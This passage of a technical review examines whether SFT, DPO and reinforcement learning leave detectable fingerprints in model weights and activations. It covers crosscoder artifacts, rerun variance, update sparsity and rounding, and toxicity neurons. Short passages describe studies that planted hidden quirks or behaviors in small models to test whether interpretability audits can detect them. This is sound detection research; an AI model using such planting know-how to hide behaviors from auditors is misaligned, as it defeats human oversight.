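The first is complete shrinkage. Suppose a feature fires with strength 1 and its true length in some model is $a$. The crosscoder learns the length $b$ that minimizes $(a-b)^2 + \lambda b$, where $\lambda$ is the size of the penalty. This length is $a - \lambda/2$, or zero if $a$ is smaller than $\lambda/2$. At $\lambda = 0.4$, a feature with length 1 in the chat model and 0.15 in the base model gets lengths of 0.8 and 0. It looks exclusive to the chat model, though training only made it stronger.

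The second is latent decoupling. The crosscoder can represent a shared concept with one feature that has both a base and a chat direction, or with two features that fire together, each with only one of those directions. The penalty is the same either way, so it doesn't favor the single feature, which is the correct description. Minder and colleagues found such pairs in which the two directions were identical.

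Latent scaling detects these artifacts by measuring how much of each supposedly chat-only feature is present in the base model's activations. It finds the multiple $\beta$ of the feature that best fits the base activations and divides it by the best multiple for the chat activations. The ratio is near 0 if the feature is specific to the chat model and near 1 if it is equally present in both. Fitting the part of the base activations that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct reveals shrinkage, and fitting the part that it did reconstruct reveals decoupling. On the pretrained and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, the original crosscoder produced 3,176 chat-only features, and most of them failed this test.

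They dropped the penalty and instead kept only a fixed number of the strongest features across each batch of inputs (BatchTopK). Without the penalty, nothing pushes small directions toward zero, and a decoupled pair takes two of those places instead of the one a shared feature needs. Most of the chat-only features in the new crosscoder passed.

Crosscoders can also classify features as shared when they differ between models. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) compared a standard model with a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its MLP blocks. The crosscoder classified many features as shared even though their directions in the two models were almost unrelated, and in some cases exactly opposite. This is less of a worry for two descendants of the same base model, whose activations are far more alike.

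A more relevant problem is that crosscoders can miss small changes. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, point out that after narrow fine-tuning the changed features are rare and contribute little to the reconstruction error, so common shared features take nearly all of the limited places. That could easily happen with a short preference-training run as well. Several designs try to fix it:

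- Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, found that exclusive features tend to fire often and to mix several meanings, which makes them hard to interpret. Their variant sets aside some features that must be shared, to absorb what the models have in common.
- Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, also reserve features for each model and fix the other model's direction at zero. On synthetic data with known answers, this found more of the truly exclusive concepts but generally raised the rate of false positives.
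- Kassem and colleagues add a loss term for the difference between the two models' activations, which only the non-shared features may explain. In ten models with deliberately planted behaviors, the resulting features could switch the behavior on or off.

Jiralerspong and Bricken defend the extra false positives on the grounds that missing a feature in a safety audit is worse than flagging too many. In a search for fingerprints, false positives are worse than misses, because a feature wrongly marked as exclusive to a DPO model would look just like a fingerprint. None of these designs can establish whether an exclusive feature is new or an old one that now fires on different inputs. Minder and colleagues list this as an open problem for crosscoders.

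### Activation patching

Weight deltas show what changed, and probes, autoencoders and crosscoders find patterns in activations. To learn whether a pattern affects the output, researchers have to change the activations. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes the standard technique, which is to save an activation from one run of the model, write it over the corresponding activation in a run on a different input, and observe how the output changes. If copying one attention head's output from "The capital of France is" into a run on "The capital of Italy is" shifts the answer from Rome toward Paris, that head carries information about the country.

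Activation patching shows that an activation has an effect, but only for a particular replacement and a particular metric. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, found that changing the output metric or the method for corrupting the input could lead to quite different conclusions about which components matter. *Agentic Large Language Models* therefore goes too far in describing patching evidence as definitive.

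Minder and colleagues added chat-specific features to the base model's middle-layer activations, ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers, and measured the KL divergence from the chat model's normal output. Adding the most chat-specific half of the BatchTopK features reduced the divergence near the start of the response by 50%, while adding the other half reduced it by 6%. With the original crosscoder, the same ranking did not identify the features that reduced the divergence most. All the BatchTopK features together reduced the divergence over full responses by only 59%, so they did not capture a good part of what chat training had changed.

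About 40% of the chat-only features fired mainly on template tokens, the markers that separate the user's message from the model's reply. Replacing the activations at those tokens alone brought the output at least as close to the chat model's output as adding the most chat-specific half of the features did. An experiment on text without a chat template could therefore miss much of what post-training changed.

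### How far apart do reruns land?

These comparisons usually involve one base model and one trained model. Training again with a different random seed would produce a different model, and even ordinary test scores can differ substantially between the two runs. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) repeated a LoRA training recipe with new seeds, which changed only the initial adapter weights and the order of the examples. On a benchmark of 1,000 items, the usual error margin from the choice of items is about 3.4 percentage points, and the variation between runs was roughly twice that.

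Chen and colleagues applied the same check to model internals. They trained Qwen3-1.7B on function calling, in which a model translates a request into a correctly formatted call to a program. Four SFT runs used 900 examples for 29 steps. The DPO runs used 398 preference pairs, and they examined four of them at each of 12, 29 and 60 steps. SFT and DPO trained rank-16 LoRA adapters on the attention matrices, 0.37% of the model's parameters. Six GRPO runs trained all the weights for 100 to 300 steps.

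To compare the models, they built a graph of features that fire together:

1. Run the model on 500 passages of general text and save the residual stream at the last token, at layers 14 and 22.
2. Convert each saved vector into its 50 strongest features, with dictionaries trained only on the base model.
3. For each passage, multiply the strength of every active feature at layer 14 by that of every active feature at layer 22, and keep the 2,000 largest products.
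4. Average over the passages and keep the 10,000 strongest pairs as the edges of the graph.

The distance between two models is one minus the overlap of their edge sets, where the overlap is the number of edges in both graphs divided by the number in either:

$$D = 1 - \frac{|E_1\cap E_2|}{|E_1\cup E_2|}$$

A distance of 0.06 means about 310 of the 10,000 edges differ. The rerun band is the range of distances between runs of the same recipe. A run counts as outside the band if its distance from the base is greater than the largest distance between any two reruns.

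| Recipe | Distance between reruns | Distance from base | Runs outside the band |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, 29 steps | 0.0344–0.0381 | 0.0571–0.0615 | 5 of 5 |
| SFT on Llama-3.1-8B | 0.0222–0.0257 | 0.0442–0.0452 | 4 of 4 |
| DPO, 12 steps | 0.0298–0.0325 | 0.0317–0.0336 | 3 of 4 |
| DPO, 29 steps | 0.0303–0.0334 | 0.0317–0.0356 | 1 of 4 |
| DPO, 60 steps | 0.0294–0.0329 | 0.0317–0.0367 | 3 of 4 |
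| GRPO, 100–300 steps | 0.0354–0.0394 | 0.0338–0.0386 | 0 of 5 |

(The first row includes an earlier SFT run, and the last row leaves out a GRPO run whose weights no longer exist.)

SFT clearly changed the graph more than rerunning SFT did. But two SFT runs differed from each other by more than half as much as either differed from the base, so much of any single before-and-after comparison would not recur in a second run. The SFT result also held with 20 reruns, with a random dictionary in place of the trained one (measured against the GRPO band), and with training of all the weights. Full training with the same data, steps and learning rate moved the graph by 0.308 to 0.319, about five times as far as LoRA.

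DPO is at the edge of its band. Its distance from the base hardly changed between 12 and 60 steps, but the number of runs outside the band fell from three to one and then rose back to three. At 29 steps, the number outside also ranged from none to three of the four runs depending on which of five activation measures was used, whereas all 20 SFT runs were outside on all five.

GRPO did not stand out from its band, although it raised accuracy on 100 held-out function-calling problems from 53% to about 89%. Chen and colleagues rightly do not conclude that GRPO changed behavior without changing internals, since they measured accuracy on function calls but distance on general text. When they built the graphs from function-calling prompts, the reruns varied so much that even SFT was undetectable. The GRPO band also mixes different step counts and one altered reward, which widens it and makes an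 effect harder to detect.

A technical problem that Chen and colleagues discovered late may explain the DPO numbers. Rebuilding a graph from exactly the same weights on a different type of GPU moved it by 0.030 to 0.037, which is as far as DPO moved it. Presumably, small rounding differences reorder the edges near the 10,000-edge cutoff. Chen and colleagues rebuilt the graphs behind their main comparisons on one type of GPU, and a trend they had reported earlier, in which more DPO steps put more runs outside the band, disappeared. But any small change to the weights could also reorder these edges, even on a single type of GPU. If so, most of the measured DPO distance could be noise, and the graph would be poorly suited to measuring effects of that size.

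### What a few reruns can prove

SFT's distance from the base was 17.8 standard deviations above the average distance between reruns. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because four runs give only six rerun distances, and those aren't independent since each run appears in three of them. Chen and colleagues proved that $k$ reruns can't support a $p$-value below $1/(k+1)$, however large the effect.

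Suppose training changes the graph no more than rerunning the recipe does. The base is then like one more run, which makes $k+1$ interchangeable models. Call a model the odd one out if it is farther from every other model than any two of the others are from each other. At most one model can fit this description. If A and C both did, then for any third model G, A would be farther from G than C is, and C would be farther from G than A is, which is impossible. Since every model is equally likely to be the odd one out, the chance that the base is the odd one out is at most $1/(k+1)$.

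With four reruns this bound is 1/5, and reaching the conventional 0.05 takes 19 reruns. Chen and colleagues later trained 20 SFT runs for this reason, which lowers the bound to 1/21. The bound also assumes that the base would behave like another run, but the base is the starting point of all the runs. Conversely, a model inside the band may still have changed. If every DPO run shifted the same few edges, the shift would cancel in comparisons between runs and add only slightly to the distance from the base.

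Comparing two recipes directly is cheaper, and it is closer to what a fingerprint requires. At 29 steps, every SFT run was farther from the base than every DPO run: the SFT distances started at 0.0571 and the DPO distances ended at 0.0356. If the recipe made no difference, the labels "SFT" and "DPO" would be arbitrary. There are 70 ways to divide eight runs into two groups of four, and only two of them separate the runs completely, one with SFT on top and one with DPO on top. The chance of such a split is therefore 2/70, or 1/35. (Chen and colleagues calculated this after seeing the data.)

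The two recipes differ in more than the objective, though. The DPO learning rate was one-tenth of the SFT rate, and a lower rate moves the weights less under any loss. The recipes also used different numbers of examples and different dropout, which randomly disables parts of the adapter during training. Chen and colleagues did not report an SFT run at the DPO learning rate, which would have been an obvious control.

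This problem affects most of the literature. Chen and colleagues note that Sinha and colleagues did not compare the differences between objectives with the spread across repeated runs. Some of the "alignment signatures" that Sinha and colleagues report may be real, but we can't tell which without reruns.

### Signatures that came from somewhere else

Chen and colleagues also found several apparent effects of training that had other causes. For example, the top 1% of active layer-22 features received 42.9% of the total edge weight in the GRPO model's graph and 42.7% in the base model's. Shuffling the weights among the edges of the base graph lowered the share to about 33%, so someone who examined only the GRPO model could have reported a highly significant concentration and wrongly attributed it to reinforcement learning.

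They describe this base as pretrained and free of reinforcement learning. That may not be quite right, because the model answered function-calling prompts with long reasoning monologues until they turned this mode off, which would be unusual for a model that has only been pretrained. Their second example, the pretrained Gemma 2 2B, doesn't have this problem, and its weight was also concentrated, with 34.7% going to the top 1%.

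Dictionary size produced another false signature. An early draft reported that concentration rose from 51.1% in a 1.7-billion-parameter model to 84.0% in an 8-billion-parameter one, but the first number came from a different and much smaller model. The corrected rise was from 71.1% to 84.0%. This measured the share held by the top 1% of all dictionary entries, which was 328 features for the smaller model and 655 for the larger one, because the larger model's dictionary had twice as many entries. Among active features only, the share fell from 42.7% to 35.2%.

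A third trap is measuring sparsity by the average number of active features per token. The dictionary in this experiment always keeps 50, so the average was exactly 50 for every Qwen3-1.7B model and could not test some researchers' expectation that reinforcement learning narrows the set of features a model uses.

### A changed graph is not a changed mechanism

Of the edges present in the base and all six GRPO graphs but missing after SFT, 63% by weight led to a single feature, which responds to numbers, whitespace and markup and fires on most tokens. This feature and its main source features fired together less strongly after SFT, but the causal link between them was no weaker. When Chen and colleagues removed those source features at layer 14, the target's activation rose by 4.9% in the base model and 5.7% in the SFT model.

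A larger test, with rules fixed in advance, gave mixed results. It took the layer-14 features that had edges only in the SFT graph, replaced their contributions with those from another prompt, and measured the change in the model's output on 4,816 new passages. In the main version, with all 10,000 edges, this changed the SFT model's output 12 times as much as replacing random features that fire equally often (3.5 times by the median). So the features in the changed part of the graph affect the output.

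Chen and colleagues next tested whether these features mattered more after SFT than before. They ran the same replacement in the base model and used features found only in the base graph as a comparison. If SFT had given its features a new role, those features should have gained importance relative to the comparison features. Instead, they lost a little importance, both with 10,000 edges and with the strongest 5,000. With only 2,000 edges, the comparison features had less effect than random ones, so the researchers couldn't draw a conclusion under the rules. They therefore dropped the claim that SFT rewires the model and now claim that it displaces the graph.

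### The Tulu 3 stages

The experiments above used short training runs. To study a full-scale pipeline, Chen and colleagues used Tulu 3, a public series of models that starts from the pretrained Llama-3.1-8B and includes a checkpoint after each training stage. The last stage, reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, has two versions, one trained with PPO and one with GRPO. Both start from the same DPO checkpoint.

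| Models compared | Distance |
|---|---|
| Pretrained and SFT | 0.331 |
| SFT and DPO | 0.204 |
| DPO and PPO | 0.042 |
| DPO and GRPO | 0.094 |
| PPO and GRPO | 0.097 |

SFT again changed the graph most, but this time DPO also changed it a lot. This DPO stage trained all the weights on 271,000 preference pairs. The DPO loss therefore doesn't always have as little effect as it did in the small LoRA runs. Reinforcement learning changed the graph least, and the two reinforcement learning versions differ from each other at least as much as either differs from the DPO checkpoint.

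With only one SFT checkpoint and one DPO checkpoint, we can't tell how much these distances would vary across reruns. The PPO and GRPO versions are the only available pair, and they differ in more than the seed. Even two runs that differed only in seed could not give a p-value below $1/3$. The order of the stages is also fixed, and SFT may move the graph farthest partly because it comes first.

### Reruns with planted behaviors

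A second study measured reruns differently, and its results are more encouraging about noise but less encouraging about fingerprints. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) trained 61 small models to have harmless quirks, such as believing false facts about baking cakes or favoring Italian food. They used several forms of SFT and DPO and adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. Then they tested how easily four interpretability tools could reveal the quirk from the model's activations.

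For the cake quirk, they repeated the training with three different orderings of the data. The scores barely changed in most cases, and even the exceptions varied much less than the scores of different training methods. The training method therefore does affect how visible a behavior is inside a model, by more than the data order does. (Three orderings of one quirk, and a fairly hard one to detect, is admittedly a small sample.)

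But no method had a consistent effect. The ranking of methods differed between quirks and sometimes changed when the base model was an instruction-tuned Gemma 3 model instead of OLMo2-1B, which is similar in size. New training data for the same quirk also shifted the scores. The most consistent result was that quirks were usually hard to detect when the researchers had mixed the quirk data into OLMo's original DPO stage. Applying DPO afterward on separate quirk data did not reliably have this effect, which suggests that how the data entered training mattered more than the DPO loss.

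## Do the objectives change the weights in different ways?

The weight delta is the most direct place to look for a fingerprint, and one simple statistic, update sparsity, seemed to separate the objectives well. Update sparsity is the share of weights whose stored values are the same before and after a training stage. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) measured it in public checkpoints and found that it was 6% to 15% after SFT, but 68.5% to 96% after reinforcement learning or preference training.

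### How many weights stay the same?

Mukherjee and colleagues count DPO and its variants as reinforcement learning, so the result covers both offline and online objectives. (PRIME, in the last row below, is an online method that also rewards intermediate steps of an answer.)

| Objective | Model | Unchanged, tolerance $10^{-5}$ | Unchanged, tolerance $10^{-8}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Tulu 3 8B | 81.4% | 76.0% |
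| DPO | Tulu 3 70B | 95.2% | 87.6% |
| KTO | Eurus 7B | 96.0% | 71.8% |
| SimPO | Llama 3 8B | 86.5% | 79.5% |
| ORPO | Mistral 7B | 76.9% | 73.2% |
| PPO | Math-Shepherd 7B | 80.8% | 52.5% |
| GRPO | DeepSeekMath 7B | 68.5% | 68.1% |
| PRIME | Eurus-2 7B | 77.0% | 75.3% |

The changed weights were spread fairly evenly over the layers and matrices, except that the small normalization layers hardly changed. The updates were also nearly full-rank, with an average rank over 99% of the maximum in four models trained with DPO, KTO, GRPO and PRIME. A few changes scattered over a matrix are usually enough for full rank. The identity matrix, for example, has full rank with only one nonzero entry per row. These sparse updates therefore differ from LoRA updates, which change nearly every entry but have low rank.

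The two columns of percentages differ because the main results treat two values as equal if they are within $10^{-5}$ of each other, so a weight of 0.0001 could change by 10% and still count as unchanged. With a stricter tolerance, the share of the PPO model's weights that count as unchanged drops from 80.8% to 52.5%.

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, replaced the fixed tolerance with a relative one that counts a weight as unchanged only if its stored bits are identical. By this measure, SFT left 0.6% to 18.8% of the weights unchanged, and reinforcement learning left 36% to 92%. The gap is narrower than with the fixed tolerance, but it remains. The choice of tolerance matters a lot for individual models. For DeepScaleR, a 1.5-billion-parameter math model trained with GRPO, Zhu and colleagues report that 53.8% of the weights were unchanged. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026),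 in *Sparsity Curse*, used the fixed tolerance on the same pair of checkpoints and got 77.4%.

The more careful table includes only GRPO and similar online methods, so we can't use it to determine whether DPO belongs with reinforcement learning. The ranges for SFT and reinforcement learning also overlap in a larger sample. Wu and colleagues list one SFT model with 60% of its weights unchanged and one reinforcement learning model with 47%, so a 50% cutoff would misclassify both.

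### The same objective can give sparse or dense updates

Mukherjee and colleagues attribute the sparsity mainly to the training data. They argue that a model needs little change to learn from responses to which it already gives a high probability. Online methods sample from the model itself, and DPO usually follows SFT on similar text. They ruled out two other explanations, the KL penalty and gradient clipping, by training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct using GRPO with and without them. The sparsity was 69.8% with the KL penalty and 68.8% without it.

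They also found cases in which the data and the objective pull apart:

- SFT on Qwen2.5-Math-7B's own filtered answers left 91% of the weights unchanged.
- RAFT++, which repeats this kind of SFT with fresh samples, left 69% unchanged.
- Zephyr-7B-beta, a DPO model whose training data they classify as far from the model's own distribution, kept only 8%.

So SFT can be sparse and DPO can be dense, which is already enough to sink sparsity as a fingerprint of the objective.

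The explanation itself is less certain, because the ORPO model doesn't fit it. ORPO trained the pretrained Mistral 7B directly on a fixed dataset, with no earlier SFT stage to bring the model closer to that data, and its loss includes the SFT loss. Both of these should have made the update dense, yet 77% of the weights didn't change.

Sparsity also varies a good deal among models trained with the same objective. The released Tulu 3 8B DPO model left 81% of its weights unchanged. When Mukherjee and colleagues ran DPO themselves from the same SFT checkpoint, with a batch size of 32, the figure was 63% on Tulu's preference data and 85% on another dataset. That 22-point spread is larger than the 10-point difference between a DPO model (87%) and a PRIME model (77%) that started from the same Eurus-2 checkpoint.

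### How rounding hides small changes

Developers usually store language model weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format with about eight significant binary digits. Near a weight $w$, neighboring bfloat16 values are between $|w|/256$ and $|w|/128$ apart, and a change smaller than half that gap rounds back to the old value. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (Miahi and Belilovsky, 2026) uses $|w|/256$ as a rough threshold for a change that remains visible after rounding.

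Take a weight of about 0.02 that starts exactly on a stored value. The gap to the next value is 0.000122, so the weight has to drift by 0.000061 before its stored value changes. If it drifts by the same amount in the same direction at every step:

| Drift per step | Total after 50 steps | Stored value after 50 steps | First visible change |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{-6}$ | 0.00005 | unchanged | step 62 |
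| $10^{-5}$ | 0.0005 | four values away | step 7 |
| $8\times10^{-5}$ | 0.004 | about 33 values away | step 1 |

This assumes that the training software also keeps a 32-bit copy of the weights, as is standard, so that small steps can add up. Without that copy, steps of $10^{-6}$ and $10^{-5}$ would both be lost to rounding and the weight would never change.

The drift per step in the table mostly reflects the learning rate. Adam, the usual optimizer, divides each weight's average gradient by the gradient's typical size, so a weight with a steady gradient moves by about the learning rate at each step, whatever the scale of the loss.

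Miahi and Belilovsky measured gradients and weight changes in GRPO runs on five models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, at a learning rate of $3\times10^{-6}$. About 99% of the weights had a nonzero gradient at each step, but about 99% of the bfloat16 values stayed the same from one step to the next because the updates were too small to change them. This is hard to reconcile with the account in Mukherjee and colleagues' paper, where 72% of the weights in a PRIME run remain untouched throughout training.

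Zhu and colleagues tested the rounding explanation by raising the learning rate in reinforcement learning, and the sparsity largely disappeared. Their paper and one by Miahi and Belilovsky also cite earlier work in which the sparsity vanished when researchers trained in 32-bit precision.

### The learning rate as a confound

Learning rates typically differ enough between training stages to affect how easily a stored weight changes. *WildTrace*, which reran the post-training pipeline of the open model Olmo 3, used $8\times10^{-5}$ for SFT and $10^{-6}$ for both DPO and reinforcement learning. For the example weight above, one steady SFT step is enough to change the stored value, while DPO or reinforcement learning needs 62 such steps. The SFT stage also used more data, with two passes over 2.15 million examples, compared with one pass over 260,000 pairs for DPO.

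This would explain why DPO resembles reinforcement learning in the sparsity results, even though it trains on a fixed dataset as SFT does. Mukherjee and colleagues used a learning rate of $5\times10^{-7}$ for both DPO and PRIME in the runs whose settings they list. Sparsity may only distinguish high learning rates from low ones.

The obvious test is to train models with SFT, DPO and GRPO from one checkpoint, at the same learning rate and for the same number of steps, and compare the weight changes. Released checkpoints can't provide this test because their training settings differ and developers don't always publish them. Li's experiments matched the learning rate but compared benchmark scores rather than weights. The closest comparison in the sparsity literature is UniReason, a pair of models that one group trained from Qwen3-14B-Base, one with SFT and one with GRPO. SFT left 18.8% of the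 weights unchanged and GRPO left 68.3%. The gap is large, but the two runs may have used different learning rates.

The number of weights that change probably also depends on how consistently the gradients point the same way, not only on the learning rate. At $10^{-6}$ per step, a weight whose steps have random signs typically takes about 3,700 steps to travel as far as a weight that always moves the same way travels in 62. An objective whose gradients keep changing direction would therefore leave more weights unchanged, even at the same learning rate. Wang and colleagues found that most PPO steps contribute little to the final answers, which suggests that PPO could be such an objective. Changing gradient directions might also help explain why 86% of DeepSeek-R1-Zero's weights were unchanged after more than 8,000 steps of GRPO.

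The age of the responses seems to matter less. When Miahi and Belilovsky trained the model on responses up to 31 steps out of date, more than 98.5% of the stored values still stayed the same at each step.

In practice, developers can't choose the learning rate freely. In Miahi and Belilovsky's experiments, GRPO became unstable above about $5\times10^{-6}$. If online reinforcement learning only works at low rates, a very dense update is decent evidence that a model wasn't trained with it. Someone who inspects ordinary public models might guess from sparsity whether a model was trained with SFT and be right most of the time. But the guess depends on the usual training recipe rather than the objective itself, so a developer could defeat it by running SFT at a lower rate.

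### Which weights change?

Objectives might still be distinguishable by which weights they change, rather than how many. Mukherjee and colleagues compared pairs of runs and measured what share of the weights changed in one run also changed in the other. Two DPO runs that differed only in random seed had an overlap of 60.5%, compared with 36.7% expected by chance. For DPO and PRIME runs from the same Eurus-2 checkpoint, 59.1% of the weights that DPO changed also changed under PRIME, compared with 23.0% expected by chance.

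A fingerprint would need the opposite pattern, with high overlap within an objective and low overlap between objectives. Zhu and colleagues also found overlap across training runs, in five reinforcement learning models that descend from one 1.5-billion-parameter model but differ in data and algorithm. In one layer they examined closely, the weights that changed in both of two runs, as a fraction of those that changed in either, averaged 0.55 to 0.60 depending on the matrix, compared with 0.37 to 0.47 expected by chance. The changes formed stripes along particular rows and columns, and the stripes appeared early in training.

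Zhu and colleagues attribute the shared positions to the geometry of the pretrained model, which steers updates toward some weights and away from others. When they rotated the base model's weights in a way that preserves its outputs, the overlap between runs disappeared. They argue that rounding can't be the full cause, because the training software accumulates updates in 32 bits.

Rounding could explain part of this, however. Smaller updates are enough to visibly change small weights, so the same small weights would tend to change in every run from a given base model. Rotating the weights also changes which entries are small, so the rotation test doesn't clearly separate the two explanations. Under either explanation, an investigator can learn more about the base model than about the objective from the positions of the changed weights.

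### Singular values and singular vectors

Several papers look past individual weights to the structure of whole matrices. Any weight matrix $W$ can be written as a sum of simple parts:

$$W = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^\top$$

Each part measures how far the input points along the direction $v_i$, multiplies the result by the singular value $\sigma_i$, and writes it out along the direction $u_i$. The directions $u_i$ and $v_i$ are the singular vectors, and those with the largest singular values are the principal directions. Training can make a part stronger or weaker by changing $\sigma_i$, or it can rotate the directions, so that the layer responds to different inputs or writes different outputs.

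Two papers from 2025 seem to disagree about whether reinforcement learning rotates the singular directions of the weights less than SFT does. Zhu and colleagues report that reinforcement learning preserves the singular values and rotates the principal directions only a little, while SFT distorts the values and rotates the directions more. In *RL Is Neither a Panacea Nor a Mirage*, Jin, Lv and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.2-11B on a card game in which the model combines four numbers to reach 24. When they plotted how far each singular direction had rotated, the curves for SFT and PPO coincided. The angles began at 25 to 30 degrees for the leading directions and rose toward 90 for the later ones.

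The disagreement looks smaller given that Jin and colleagues started PPO from the SFT checkpoint. If they measured both curves from the pretrained model, the PPO curve includes all of the SFT rotation, and a small PPO update would hardly change it. The paper doesn't make clear whether they did, and it is an early draft with to-do notes still in the text.

Equal angles also don't imply equal rotations, because singular vectors can turn by the same angle in different directions. When Jin and colleagues replaced the singular vectors of the PPO version of Llama with those of the SFT version, its accuracy on a variant of the game with different card values fell from 16.2% to 10.6%. The two sets of vectors must therefore have differed in ways that affected accuracy. For Qwen the drop was much smaller, from 19.8% to 19.0%.

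A different problem with Zhu and colleagues' comparison is the size of the updates, since a larger update will usually rotate a matrix more under any objective. *GRRR* (Qi, Tang and Zhu, 2026) measured the size of updates relative to the original weights in 12 training chains, each made up of a base model and the models trained from it. SFT updates ranged from 0.6% to 29%, and the DPO and reinforcement learning updates that followed SFT ranged from 0.03% to 0.7%. These ranges barely overlap, but where they do, the difference between objectives mostly disappears. An SFT update of 0.6% to Qwen2.5-Math-7B changed singular values by at most 0.04% of the largest one, averaged over matrices, and Zephyr's DPO update of 0.7% changed them by 0.03%.

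(Zephyr's was also the largest of the updates that followed SFT. Its low sparsity may therefore have as much to do with the size of the update as with unfamiliar data.)

Zhu and colleagues also have evidence that doesn't depend on comparing update sizes, from restricting reinforcement learning to different subsets of weights. Training went worst when it could update only the weights that contribute most to the principal directions, and it closely tracked an unrestricted run when it could update only small weights away from those directions. This suggests that reinforcement learning doesn't need the principal directions. But the evidence is about which updates work, and an investigator with only a finished model can't rerun the training to check.

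### Do the updates point in different directions?

The direction of a weight delta doesn't depend on its length, so it is a better candidate for a fingerprint than sparsity or size. Directions are again usually compared using cosine similarity, which is 0 for unrelated updates and negative for opposing ones. Two random vectors with millions of entries have a cosine very close to 0, so even 0.01 can be well above chance.

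Qi and colleagues used this measure on the part of each update that mixes the base model's singular directions. When DPO or reinforcement learning followed SFT, its update was almost orthogonal to the SFT update, with cosines below 0.008. Six of the 12 cosines were slightly but significantly negative, so in those cases the later stage undid a little of the SFT update. Three were slightly positive, and three were consistent with chance.

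Updates from separate runs that began at the same base model were more alike, with cosines from 0.003 to 0.146 once one unusual pair is set aside:

| Pair of separate runs from one base | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|
| Two reinforcement learning runs | 0.003–0.037 |
| SFT and reinforcement learning | 0.009–0.146 |
| Two SFT runs | 0.022 |

The two most similar runs have different objectives. If the objective determined the direction of the weight change, runs with the same objective should be the most alike. This suggests that the objective's effect is small compared with everything else that varies. It doesn't show that the objective has no effect, because there are only seven pairs and they differ in data and many other settings.

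The UniReason pair is unusual because its SFT and GRPO updates look nearly identical, but this similarity is probably an artifact of how they were measured. Qi and colleagues report a cosine of 0.98 between the two updates and conclude that the objective hardly matters once data and compute are matched, which would be the most important result in this literature if it held. They measured both updates from Qwen3-14B, which has already been through post-training, whereas Zhu and colleagues list Qwen3-14B-Base as the starting point of both runs. If Zhu and colleagues are right, each measured update includes the whole difference between those two Qwen models, and this shared difference would make almost any pair look alike.

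The sizes fit this explanation. The measured GRPO update is 8.25% of the size of the original weights, while four of the other five reinforcement learning updates from a base model are 0.5% or less. If GRPO actually moved the weights very little, and SFT moved them at right angles to the shared difference, the cosine would be the ratio of the two measured sizes, 8.25% to 8.4%, or 0.98. Repeating the measurement from Qwen3-14B-Base would show whether this explanation is correct.

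Wu and colleagues also compared reinforcement learning models layer by layer, using two 1.5-billion-parameter models and two 7-billion-parameter models, and found that the weight updates were nearly orthogonal throughout. This is compatible with the overlap in positions, because two runs can change the same weights by unrelated amounts. By contrast, Wu and colleagues describe SFT models as converging along shared directions.

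The best support for that contrast comes from *SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026), which used LoRA to train one 1.5-billion-parameter model separately on math, science, logic and code. The SFT updates for different tasks had cosine similarities of roughly 0.1 to 1 in absolute value, with some pairs pointing in opposite directions, while those for GRPO were around $10^{-5}$. Unlike sparsity, this difference doesn't follow directly from rounding.

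But the SFT updates were also about 250 times as long, with an average norm of 7.4 against 0.03. A short update may consist mostly of sampling noise, which is unrelated from one run to another. The missing control is a second GRPO run on the same task with a new seed. If two math runs were also nearly orthogonal, the low similarity between math and code would not be evidence of a difference between the tasks, though it might still help distinguish GRPO from SFT. An investigator would also need several models from the same developer to use this test, since it compares updates with each other and can't be applied to a single update.

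Other statistics that don't depend on the update's size look less promising. Qi and colleagues split each update into a part that rescales the singular values, a part that mixes the existing directions, and a part outside those directions. The rescaling part made up at most 1.1% of the update's squared size in nine of 11 SFT models and in nearly all the reinforcement learning and DPO models. The other two SFT models, at 15% and 20%, were heavily distilled reasoning models with large updates. The balance between the other two parts depended mainly on the shapes of the matrices and was almost identical for SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning within a model family.

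None of these statistics separates the preference objectives. Among the public models in the first table, those trained with DPO, KTO, SimPO and PPO all left between 80% and 96% of their weights unchanged at the usual tolerance, while DPO models range from under 10% to 95% across all of Mukherjee and colleagues' results. The size and sparsity of the changes mostly reflect the learning rate and the length of training, and their positions mostly reflect the base model. Only the direction of the changes could plausibly identify an objective, but testing that would take several runs per objective from one checkpoint, with the same data and learning rate.

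## What does DPO change when it makes a model less toxic?

Weight statistics don't explain how training changes a particular behavior. Researchers have traced such a change furthest for toxicity, in models that DPO had made less toxic. Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) did this first in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, using GPT-2 medium, a small pretrained model that was already old at the time.

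### Finding the toxic neurons

Each MLP block contains thousands of neurons, and each neuron has two vectors. The key vector $k_i$ determines how strongly the neuron fires, and the value vector $v_i$ is what it adds to the residual stream $x$ when it does:

$$\text{MLP}(x) = \sum_i m_i v_i, \qquad m_i = g(k_i\cdot x)$$

The function $g$ passes large positive inputs almost unchanged and turns negative ones into negative numbers near zero. GPT-2 medium has 24 layers with 4,096 neurons each, or about 98,000 in total.

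Lee and colleagues trained a linear probe on about 562,000 online comments with toxicity labels. Its input was the final-layer residual stream, averaged over tokens, and it classified 94% of held-out comments correctly. They then picked the 128 neurons whose value vectors were closest in direction to the probe. The closest vectors raise the probability of swear words, insults or sexual terms. Subtracting one of these vectors from the final layer lowered the average toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.305 on 1,199 prompts that tend to provoke toxic text.

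The DPO training set contained 24,576 preference pairs built from Wikipedia sentences. In each pair, the preferred response was GPT-2's most likely continuation, and the rejected response was a toxic continuation produced by using the probe to push GPT-2's activations toward toxicity as it wrote. Training on these pairs lowered the toxicity score to 0.208 and made the model slightly worse at predicting ordinary text.

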